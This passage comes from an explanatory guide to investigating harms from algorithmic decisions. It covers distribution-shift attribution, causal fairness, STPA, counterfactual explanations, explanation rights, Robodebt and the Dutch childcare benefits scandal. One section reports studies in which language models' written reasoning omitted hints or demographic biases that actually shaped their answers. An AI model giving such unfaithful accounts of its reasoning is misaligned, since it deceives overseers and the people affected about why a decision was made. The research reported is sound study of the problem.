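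If the mix changes first, the total goes from 3.6% to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2%. The mix then accounts for 1.6 points of the increase, and the higher error rate for the remaining 1.6. If the error rate changes first, the total goes to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 14 = 4.4%. The error rate then accounts for 0.8 points and the mix for 2.4.

Both calculations are correct. The change in mix alone would have added 1.6 points, and the change in error rate alone 0.8. The remaining 0.8 points arise only because both changed, and come from the extra irregular earners who are affected by the extra errors. Each calculation attributes these points to whichever change it applies second.

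The economist Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. They avoid the choice of order by averaging each change's contribution over every possible order. The mix gets (1.6 + 2.4) / 2 = 2.0 points and the error rate gets (1.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.2. This splits the 0.8 points that depend on the order equally between the two changes.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) instead compares the two periods on a shared population, made up mainly of the types of people who are common in both. If p and q are a type's shares before and after, its weight is proportional to pq / (p + q). Here that gives 72% steady earners and 28% irregular ones. The change in error rates accounts for 0.28 × 4 = 1.12 points, and the change in the mix accounts for the other 2.08. The shared population is useful because an agency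 cannot compare error rates for types of people it never assessed in one of the two periods.

| How the investigator divides the rise | Mix of claimants | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mix changes first | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Error rate changes first | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Shapley average | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Shared population | 2.08 | 1.12 |

The result also depends on how finely the investigator groups people. If the irregular earners now include more people with three employers, whom the system has always flagged more often, an investigator who grouped claimants by number of employers would attribute part of the 1.2 points to the change in the mix of claimants rather than to a change in the error rate.

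Cai and colleagues match each part to a repair. If the new population has more of the hard cases already in the training data, developers can give those cases more weight and retrain. If the new population includes kinds of people the training data hardly covered, developers need new data about them. If the same features now go with different outcomes, developers need new outcome data or an extra feature that explains the difference.

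They tested this advice on census data by creating the problem themselves. A model that predicted whether people in West Virginia had jobs was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had left out education, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. Their method attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between features and outcomes, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data had too many people aged 25 or under, and reweighting the same data raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the method indicated that new data was needed, and using new data raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

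A repair can also reduce one source of error while increasing another. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains image classifiers to find features that look the same in old and new satellite photographs. The method reduced the loss from unfamiliar features, but the features it found predicted land use less reliably in the new photographs, and overall accuracy did not improve.

Real changes rarely have only two parts. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide a loss of performance among many possible causes. The method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. For example, if self-employment makes earnings irregular, and irregular earnings lead to missing documents, a rise in self-employment will increase all three in the records. Without the graph, an analyst might treat them as three separate causes, even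 though only self-employment changed independently.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing many older patients, and tested it on data from the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the drop in performance to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then reduced the drop by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the few Southern cases available. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew that age was part of the problem because they had removed the older patients themselves. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

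The causal graph is the weak point, because data alone usually cannot show the direction of causation. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, therefore do not use one. They also object that averages can hide large losses for some people. A hospital model's accuracy might fall only from 85% to 83% overall but much further for patients with one disease. They first test whether any sufficiently large subgroup has suffered an unacceptable loss in performance, and then whether a change in a few variables could explain that loss.

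Singh and colleagues' second test keeps an explanation on the list unless the data rule it out. With few cases, the data rule out very little, so the list may be long and an expert still has to find the real cause, as they recommend.

An agency choosing a repair can estimate how many people each repair would spare from errors today, and it may not need to divide the rise among its causes. Returning irregular earners' error rate to 10% would lower the overall rate from 6.8% to 5.2%. Lowering it to the steady earners' 2% would bring the overall rate down to 2%, well below where it started. An investigator who looks only at the recent rise could miss that irregular earners already faced five times the error rate of steady earners before anything changed.

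### Separating the routes to a disparity

A disparity between groups can have several causes, even in a system that never changes. In 2018, Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim showed how to divide a disparity into parts according to their causes. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), Drago Plečko and Bareinboim developed the approach into a general framework that connects measures of fairness to the mechanisms behind them.

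*Fair Enough?* (2023) sorts variables into four kinds: the sensitive attribute, the outcome, mediators (which the attribute influences and which in turn influence the outcome), and other variables. A direct effect runs straight from the attribute to the outcome, while an indirect effect runs through a mediator. A spurious effect comes from something that is associated with the attribute but not caused by it.

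For example, a benefits system might wrongly flag 3% of correctly paid citizens and 9% of correctly paid migrants. The system uses nationality as a feature. Migrants also have more irregular earnings because some employers offer them only temporary work, and they are more likely to live in a city with poor housing records.

| People and circumstances | Wrongly flagged | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 3% | |
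| Migrants, if they had the earnings they would have as citizens and the system treated them as citizens | 4% | 1 point (spurious) |
| Migrants with their own earnings, if the system treated them as citizens | 6% | 2 points (indirect) |
| Migrants as they are | 9% | 3 points (direct) |

In symbols, let a₀ be citizenship and a₁ migrant status, and let W be the pattern of earnings. Y(a₀) is the result a person would get as a citizen. Y(a₀, W(a₁)) is the result if the system treated her as a citizen but she kept a migrant's earnings. Then:

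- spurious = P(Y(a₀) | a₁) − P(Y(a₀) | a₀)
- indirect = P(Y(a₀, W(a₁)) | a₁) − P(Y(a₀) | a₁)
- direct = P(Y(a₁) | a₁) − P(Y(a₀, W(a₁)) | a₁)

The middle terms cancel, so the three parts add up to the whole gap. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives the original formula, which measures the direct effect in the opposite direction and subtracts it. The order of the steps matters here too. If the system penalises irregular earnings more heavily for migrants, swapping the direct and indirect steps changes the size of both.

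The direct effect is often the easiest to find, because the agency can change the nationality field in each migrant's record, run the system again and count the flags that disappear. Estimating the other effects requires assumptions about what migrants would have earned as citizens, which nobody can observe. For an attribute such as race, it isn't even clear what it would mean for the same person to have had a different one.

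When hidden influences make an exact answer impossible, researchers can sometimes calculate a range instead. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates such a range for the effect of race on a recidivism score.

The formula also doesn't determine which routes are acceptable. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) relies on somebody to list the "business necessity" routes beforehand, and requires the effect along every other route to be zero. In the example, the agency would have trouble justifying the use of nationality. It might defend using irregular earnings if they do predict wrong payments, but then it should reconsider how hard a review is on the people who have them. "Spurious" is an unfortunate name for the last point, because a migrant whose city keeps poor records still goes through a needless review.

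### The organisation around the software

None of these methods can explain why an agency ignored a warning, so an investigator also has to study the organisation. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and nuclear plants. One of their methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed.

Older methods, such as Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, examine a system component by component. This method lists the ways each component could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The product of the three scores is the failure's priority, so scores of 8, 3 and 5 give 120. Leveson argues that safety depends on how people and components interact, and that an accident can happen even when every component works, as in the Warsaw crash.

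Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give directions for using the method on real projects, including a chapter on organisations. It has four steps, which a benefits agency could follow like this:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss might be a family's eviction, and the hazard that the agency stops a correct payment.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. Senior managers set policy for the data team and the review office, the data team sets the threshold, and officers stop or continue payments. Appeal results should flow back up to the data team.
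3. List the unsafe control actions, meaning the decisions that could produce the hazard.
4. Work out how each one could come about, for example through a missing report or a mistaken belief.

For the third step, Thomas (2019) gives four ways an action can be unsafe. Somebody may fail to take it, as when an officer clears a claimant but does not restart her payment. Taking it may be dangerous, as when an officer stops a correct payment. It may come at the wrong time, as when a letter asking for documents arrives after the deadline. Or it may end too soon or last too long, as when a suspension continues for weeks after the claimant has sent her evidence.

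The fourth step can explain a failure that no test of the model would find. In the example from the section on thresholds, the agency began stopping payments during reviews but kept a threshold that made sense only while payments continued. The review office may have changed its policy without telling the data team, which still believed that a needless review was a minor nuisance. If so, both teams did their jobs as they understood them, and the failure came from a lack of communication between them. The agency can fix this by requiring the data team's approval before anyone changes what happens to a flagged claimant.

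*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI after applying it to three cases, one of which was a system being developed in the Netherlands to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. It expands the losses considered to include privacy, reputation and unequal treatment. It also finds that a system's role can change. The sepsis system was meant to advise doctors, but it would partly control their decisions in a hospital that required them to use it. An investigator should therefore record how much freedom staff had in practice, regardless of the system's official role.

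In all three cases, the study found missing feedback between teams. For example, some developers never spoke to the people who had collected the data they used. The study also adds a danger that STPA does not usually cover, which is that retraining or wider use can change what a system can do faster than the safeguards change. The study shows that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but it did not test whether doing so reduces harm or finds more faults than a simpler checklist would.

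The method is also labour-intensive, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which notes that it is mainly used in fields such as aviation, where failures kill people. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that AI companies start with one or two people and a single threat, and estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. A small benefits office could start with the diagram alone, which might show that nobody sends appeal results to the data team.

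Incentives partly explain why people who see a problem fail to stop it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Some said that product teams resisted changes because managers judged the teams on launches. Ethics reviews were sometimes optional, responsibility for checking a dataset was not always clear, and the people who assessed a component might have no power to act on what they found. In such a company, a reviewer may have reported the problem without anyone being required to read the report.

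The interviewees liked STPA's structure but doubted that their employers would make time for it. These were first impressions from interviews of about an hour, and only two of the 30 interviewees were engineers. The study also excluded public agencies, whose staff have no product launches but may have savings targets with a similar effect.

### Whether there is a root cause

Many investigators look for a root cause, the one underlying fault that explains the rest. Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) argues that this idea is dangerously wrong about failure in complex systems. The post quotes accident-investigation guidance that supports the idea: "To get rid of weeds you must dig up the root." For example, an agency that only repays the claimants who complained will soon receive more complaints.

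Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, a book on human error, holds that accidents have no root or primary cause, but result from several factors that are each necessary and only sufficient together. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on a method for studying past accidents, warns of "root cause seduction". People want a cause they can fix, so they settle on an operator's mistake or a technical fault, overlook management, and have the same accident again. Slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, add that the choice of root cause is arbitrary, and that an operator can almost always be blamed because one is almost always somewhere in the chain of events.

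In the earlier benefits agency example, officers who are short of time confirm 760 false flags without reading the files. All 760 errors would have been prevented if the model had not raised those flags, or if the officers had read the files. Each fault therefore explains 100% of the harm, though Shapley values would assign half to each. The files may have gone unread because of a staffing cut, and the cut may have been made to meet a savings target. The evidence does not determine how far back to trace the causes.

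But the causes may not all matter equally. Correcting the model would also spare the other 3,040 wrongly flagged claimants a needless review. Giving officers more time would not prevent those reviews, but it would also protect people from the next model's errors. The agency can compare the benefits and costs of each repair without deciding which fault is the root cause.

Some patterns have one cause that outweighs the others. In the health-care study, changing only the target removed most of the racial gap. If a rule is unlawful, no improvement further down the list can make it lawful. Dekker's claim fits organisational failures much better than it fits a wrong formula, though an investigator who finds a wrong formula still has to ask why nobody caught it.

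When an investigation spreads the causes widely, there is a risk that nobody answers for the harm. An investigator can avoid this by separating causation from responsibility. For each fault, she can record who had the authority to correct it, what that person knew, and what they did next. Rismani and colleagues count this among the benefits of a control diagram, because it connects each harm to the people who could have reduced it. The record should rely on what people could see at the time, since a warning that looks obvious after a scandal may have been one of 50 in somebody's inbox.

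## Explaining a single harmful decision

Knowing what causes a harmful pattern is not enough to explain a single decision. A broken data feed may have doubled an agency's wrongful refusals, but the agency might have refused a particular claimant anyway. An investigator looking into her case has to find out what the system did, what in her record produced the result, and whether the decision caused the harm she alleges. Each question needs its own evidence. For example, software logs can show what the system did, but the investigator needs other evidence to establish whether the refusal led to her losing her flat.

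### Running the case again

To establish what the system did, the investigator needs these records from the day of the decision:

- the inputs as the system received them, even if somebody has corrected them since
- the version of the software or model
- the rules and the threshold in force
- the score and the result
- what each member of staff saw, changed or approved, and when

The investigator can then test whether the decision is reproducible by running the case again with the same inputs, model version and rules. The system must give the same result. Suppose the log shows a score of 0.64 and the rerun gives 0.41. The developers may have retrained the model, or somebody may have overwritten the claimant's earnings. Until the investigator finds the cause, she can't use the rerun to explain the original decision.

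Passing the test shows that the records are complete enough to explain the case, but not that the decision was right, since software that applies an unlawful rule will apply it again. Rerunning the system with corrected inputs can show whether a mistake changed the result. If the agency recorded a claimant's monthly earnings as £1,900 instead of £900, and the system still refuses her claim with the right figure, the mistake made no difference.

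Language models complicate the test because the same prompt can produce different answers. The agency should keep the original prompt and output, and the investigator should run the case many times. If the model recommends refusal in 60 of 100 runs, chance played a large part in the original result, which is a good reason for an officer to decide the case afresh. The test becomes impossible once a vendor withdraws the version the agency used, so the agency's contract should guarantee access to old versions.

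### Explaining a refused loan

Once a rerun reproduces the result, the investigator can ask what in the person's record led to it. Suppose a bank awards points for three things and lends to anyone with at least 50. It refuses an applicant who has 38:

| | How the bank awards points | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 for each £1,000 a year | £24,000 | 24 |
| Time in current job | 4 for each year | 1 year | 4 |
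| Card debt | 50, minus half the percentage of the card limit in use | 80% | 10 |
| Total | | | 38 |

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to differ in her case for the decision to differ. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The bank does not have to reveal its model to produce one. It could tell this applicant that she would have got the loan if any one of these had been true:

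- She earned £36,000.
- She had been in her job for four years.
- She was using 56% of her card limit.

All three statements are correct, and so are many mixtures, such as an income of £28,000, two years in the job and 72% of the limit. To choose among them, Wachter and colleagues look for the altered record x′ that is closest to the real one, x, while still changing the decision. They measure the distance like this:

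d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The formula divides the change in each feature k by its median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much applicants typically differ on that feature. If the MADs are £8,000, three years and 20 percentage points, the three changes have distances of 1.5, 1.0 and 1.2. The closest is reaching four years in the job, which the applicant can do only by waiting. Paying off £1,200 of the £4,000 she owes on a card with a £5,000 limit would also get her the loan. That change is slightly further away by this measure, but she might manage it this month.

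The choice of explanation matters even more when the record is wrong. Suppose she is using 50% of her limit, but a credit agency sent the bank an old figure. The correct figure earns 25 points, which brings her total to 53 and gets her the loan. If the bank tells her only that she needed a higher income, its explanation accurately describes the scorecard but gives her no reason to check the card figure. She needs to see all the inputs to contest a decision.

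A counterfactual explanation also assumes that one thing in the record can change while the rest stays the same, which may not be true in practice. If the applicant finds a new job that pays £36,000, her time in her current job falls to zero. She then has 36 + 0 + 10 = 46 points, and the bank refuses her again.

Feature attribution divides the result among the features, and each feature's share depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on American credit refusal notices, accepts two methods for picking the main reasons. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other compares them with the average for all applicants.

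| | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 24 | 27 | 3 | 40 | 16 |
| Time in current job | 4 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 10 |
| Card debt | 10 | 18 | 8 | 22 | 12 |
| Total | 38 | 50 | 12 | 76 | 38 |

Card debt is the main reason by the first comparison, and income is the main reason by the second. For a scorecard that simply adds points, Shapley values give the same shortfalls if they use the same comparison groups, so they would not settle the disagreement. Both answers are correct, but the first is more useful to someone who wants to pass next time, because it explains why she fell short of people who barely passed.

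Complex models create further disagreements, because features interact or tend to move together. Suppose a model ignores age, but older applicants earn more. A method that changes one input at a time gives age no part in the result, while one that compares the scores of typical people at different ages may give it a large part. Both calculations can be sound, but the second would be a poor basis for an American refusal notice, because the CFPB allows lenders to cite only factors that the system scored. A bank should choose its method before it sees the results, or it could pick whichever gives the least embarrassing reasons.

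An explanation can also accurately describe a bad rule. In the earlier example, the law excuses late reports made for a good reason, but the agency's software penalises every late report. The agency could write to a claimant that it would have paid her if she had reported a change by 1 March. A rerun would confirm this, but an officer should have considered why she was late. She can challenge the rule only if she knows what the law requires, so the letter should state the rule's legal basis and any discretion the law allows.

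### Reasons that a language model gives

A language model can produce a fluent reason for any decision, but it generates that reason as text, just as it generates the decision, so the reason may not match what caused the decision. Researchers can test this by changing one detail of a case, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasoning mentions that detail.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks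 found a similar problem in hiring. When they gave language models realistic instructions for screening job applicants, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or sex, in favour of Black and female candidates, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias.

Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems, but an agency can still apply the method to its own cases. Suppose a model recommends refusing 200 claims and gives "gaps in the work history" as the reason each time. The agency fills in the gaps, changes nothing else, and runs the claims again. If only 70 recommendations change, the stated reason does not explain the other 130. Either the gaps made no difference to those claims, or another factor was enough by itself to produce the refusal.

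### Whether the decision caused the injury

Lawyers commonly ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the decision. The test works well in most cases. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses a claimant £900 of rent support in March, and she loses her flat in May. The refusal caused the loss if her bank statements and her landlord's letters show that the £900 would have cleared her arrears and stopped the eviction, but not if the landlord was ending the tenancy anyway to sell the flat.

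Statistics about other people can only partly explain what happened to one person. In the earlier example, 60 of the 400 claimants just above the review threshold fell into arrears, compared with 40 of the 400 just below it. If reviews never saved anyone from arrears, they caused about 20 of the 60 cases, so the chance that a review caused any one claimant's arrears is about one in three. A court that requires a cause to be more likely than not could reject all 60 claims on these figures, although about 20 are justified. Evidence about the individual can change the odds. A claimant who had never missed rent before, and whose payment came three weeks late, has a much stronger case than average. Expected harm averages over what might have happened, so it cannot establish what happened to her.

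The "but for" test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose an agency checks a claimant's savings and residence at the same time and refuses her if she fails either check. She fails both because of unrelated errors in her savings and residence data. Correcting only one error would not have changed the decision, because she would still have failed the other check. By the test, neither error caused the refusal, so the team responsible for each check can point to the other team's check.

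Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a definition of cause that can handle such cases. An event, rather than some alternative, caused one outcome rather than another if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. If the alternative had happened instead, the other outcome would have followed. The investigator may hold some of the surrounding facts as they actually were.
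3. No smaller part of the event meets the second condition by itself.

Changing only the savings result doesn't get the claimant her money, because she still fails the residence check. Changing both results does. The two failures together are therefore the cause of the refusal, and each is part of that cause.

The verdict changes if the checks run in order and the software stops at the first failure. Suppose the savings check refuses the claim, so the residence check never runs. The investigator can hold fixed the fact that the residence check did not refuse this claim. Without the savings error, the claimant would then have received her money, so that error alone is the cause. By the same reasoning, the first thief in the earlier robbery example caused the loss, although a second thief was close behind. The claimant's loss is the same whether or not the software stops at the first failure,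 but the investigator needs the log to know which error counts as the cause. The agency has to correct both errors in either case, or it will refuse her again.

To define harm in terms of causation, Beckers and colleagues add a default utility, a level of well-being to compare with the person's outcome. An event harms her if it causes an outcome that is below the default and worse than what the alternative could have produced. Like the baseline in the earlier golf clubs example, the default depends on what she was entitled to expect.

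People can disagree about which alternatives to consider as well as about the default. In one of the paper's examples, Bob's self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Its designers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so instead of alerting Bob, the car steers into a fence, which injures him less badly than the collision would have. If the car could only steer or do nothing, Beckers and colleagues count this as harm but not "strict harm", because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, since he could have avoided both the vehicle and the fence. If he is right, adding that option makes it strict harm. The paper's definition shows where the two sides differ but doesn't settle who is right. The same issue arises if a benefits agency says it could only pay or refuse a claim when it could also have phoned the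 claimant for a document.

Richens and colleagues consider the definition too permissive. They argue that an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful, and that the definition leaves too much freedom in choosing which facts to hold fixed. An example in the appendix of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* supports them. Someone must choose which of two children will live. Choosing the other child would be equally bad, yet the definition counts the choice as strictly harmful to the person who makes it, because the investigator may hold the chosen child's survival fixed while switching the choice. The actual outcome is then compared with a world where both children live, which no available choice could have brought about. Beckers and colleagues similarly object that the method Richens and colleagues use for preemption lets the investigator choose which causal paths to count.

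The definition also doesn't divide responsibility between the two checks. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper, measures the amount of harm. A claimant seeking compensation may not need responsibility to be divided, however. If she asks about the agency's refusal as a whole, the ordinary test works again, because she would have had her money without the refusal. The harder definitions matter mainly when different organisations ran the two checks and each denies liability.

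### Rights to an explanation

European law gives people some of what they need to pursue these questions. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated credit check, although her credit score was good.

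The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it applied, clearly enough for her to tell which of her data it used. It does not have to hand over the algorithm. If it claims that the information contains a trade secret, it must disclose that information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs both sides' interests, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025). The court also suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. That amounts to a counterfactual explanation, and the loan example shows why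 it should come with a list of the data used.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers some decisions that a human makes. It applies when an organisation bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the person affected considers that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A claimant could therefore use Article 86 if an officer followed a score when deciding her case, even if the GDPR right did not apply.

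It is uncertain whether she can use Article 86 yet. The provisions that the EU did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the EU postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it already applies. But the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk is in Section 1, so an agency could argue that none of them legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and a court may have to decide.

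French law has required more of public bodies since 2016. On request, they must disclose how much an algorithm contributed to a decision, the data used and their source, the weights applied to the person's case, and the operations carried out. There are exceptions, such as national security. The duty also covers software that only supports a decision. With that information, a claimant could nearly run the reproduction test herself.

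In the United States, lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, whether or not they use software. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, normally requires a lender to notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal notice must either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. If a person overruled a passing score, the reasons must come from that person's review. If a borderline score led to a review and a refusal, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

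In its 2023 guidance on how these duties apply to complex algorithms, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick the nearest item from a sample checklist if it did not reflect the real reason for their decision (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB issues guidance on notifying applicants of credit denials when using AI*, 2023). The bureau withdrew this guidance and a 2022 circular on 12 May 2025 (Morgan Lewis, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*). Regulation B still requires specific and accurate reasons, and its main changes in April 2026, as Greenberg Traurig lists them, do not affect the duty to notify. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the CFPB issued a new circular on algorithms in May 2026. His description closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular, so lenders should confirm with the bureau before they rely on it.

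A lender giving the American notice does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The bank in the example could comply by listing card debt, income and time in current job, without giving her the counterfactual explanation that paying off £1,200 would have been enough. The list would still show her that card debt counted, so she could check the figure and find the mistake.

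## What public investigations found

Explaining why one person was refused rarely shows whether the same fault has hurt thousands of others. To find out, somebody outside the agency usually has to read its files and question its staff. Ombudsmen, parliamentary committees, data protection authorities and royal commissions all do this, but their powers and findings differ. Three cases are compared here: Australia's Robodebt, which raised false welfare debts; Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets older people's funding for care at home; and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

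| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Integrated Assessment Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system worked | Software spread a year's income evenly and treated the difference as a debt | A risk model and group fraud investigations picked parents to check, and officials reclaimed whole years of benefit | A formula turns an assessor's answers into a funding level that the assessor cannot change |
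| People harmed | More than 400,000 people with unlawful debts | Tens of thousands of parents, many with a migrant background | Unknown, though hundreds have asked for a review |
| What revealed it | Complaints, tribunal rulings and test cases | A lawyer's cases, journalists and members of parliament | Complaints from families and assessors |
| Main causes found | An unlawful rule that officials had reason to doubt | A severe recovery rule and unlawful use of nationality | A law without an override, poor transparency and weak oversight |
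| What inquiries could not establish | How many people died because of it | How many parents officials singled out by nationality | How often the result is wrong |
| Repair so far | Refunds and two settlements | Cancelled debts and at least €30,000 for each recognised parent | A review route due in January 2027 |

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australians on welfare report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds only the total that each employer paid them over a longer period, often a year. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used software to compare the two sets of records. If the tax office's total was higher, the department asked the person to explain. If she did not reply or could not find her old payslips, the software recalculated her benefit using income averaging, which divides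 the total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 of the 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (The real rates were different.)

| | Actual earnings | Correct benefit | Averaged earnings | Benefit by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 13 fortnights without work | A$0 | A$600 | A$1,000 | A$200 |
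| Each of 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$200 |

She claims only when she is out of work and reports her income honestly, so she correctly receives A$600 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$7,800 in total. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 of earnings in each of those fortnights, when she earned nothing, and so reduces her calculated entitlement to A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. The department then demands the A$5,200 difference, although she owes nothing.

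The errors would not cancel out even if she had stayed on the benefit all year, because a benefit cannot fall below zero, so very high earnings in one fortnight do not reduce what she is owed in another. Her correct total would still be A$7,800, but averaging would give 26 × 200 = A$5,200 and a false debt of A$2,600. Averaging gives the right total only for people whose earnings are steady, or vary within a range where each extra dollar reduces the benefit by the same amount. Many people on welfare have irregular work, and the method was both least reliable for them and most likely to affect them.

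Before Robodebt, officers often used tax records as a lead and asked employers for the details. Under the scheme, claimants had to find those details themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. The law based the benefit on what a person earned each fortnight, which an average does not prove.

The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had repaid a total of A$751 million. The Royal Commission into the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. It was confident there had been other such deaths, but it could not count them.

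### Two inquiries into the same scheme

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on Robodebt in April 2017. The Ombudsman criticised confusing letters, poor service and the burden of finding old payslips, and recommended changes to address all three. But the Ombudsman accepted that the debts were accurate based on the information available to the department, and did not decide whether averaging was lawful. The government then cited the report to defend the scheme.

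Accuracy "on the information available" is a very weak standard. The A$5,200 debt in the example meets it, because the software calculated it correctly from the only figure it had.

The Royal Commission reached a very different conclusion in July 2023, calling the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the commission, which could compel documents and question ministers and officials under oath. It found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. It also found that the two departments involved had misled the Ombudsman's office in 2017.

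The Ombudsman already had a legal power to demand documents, but this power is of limited use to an investigator who does not know which documents exist. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Documents released under the Freedom of Information Act 1982* records that the Commission therefore recommended a legal duty on agency heads to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and a matching duty on public servants.

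Individual appeals had exposed the problem much earlier. In March 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal could have brought the issue before a court, but the department did not appeal and kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other claimants could not easily learn about the ruling. The department did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, a claimant represented by legal aid lawyers.

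Open Legal Blog Archive's *Apportionment, Robodebt and incapacity* (2023) reports that the same agencies told the Ombudsman in February 2023 about another problem, this one with "income apportionment", which they had used until the law changed in December 2020. Apportionment splits a person's pay between benefit fortnights when a pay period overlaps two of them. It differs from averaging but also assigns earnings to fortnights without evidence of when the person earned them. The blog criticises the Ombudsman's office for taking so long and reaching a weak conclusion.

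### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch Tax Administration pays childcare benefit in advance. Parents add their own contribution, pay the childminder, and may later have to prove what they spent. From the early 2010s, officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that some of them repay tens of thousands of euros. A risk model, the use of nationality and a rule on repayment all contributed.

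From 2013, the risk model scored applications by how likely they were to be wrong, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores without knowing why the scores were high. The model could also rate people on low incomes as riskier. They received the largest benefits, so errors in their favour tended to be larger.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and officials also used nationality when they looked for organised fraud. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that both practices were unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million. But the model had not selected some of the best-known victims. In 2014, a fraud team investigating a childcare agency in Eindhoven stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents who used it, many of them of Turkish origin, before establishing that they had done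 anything wrong.

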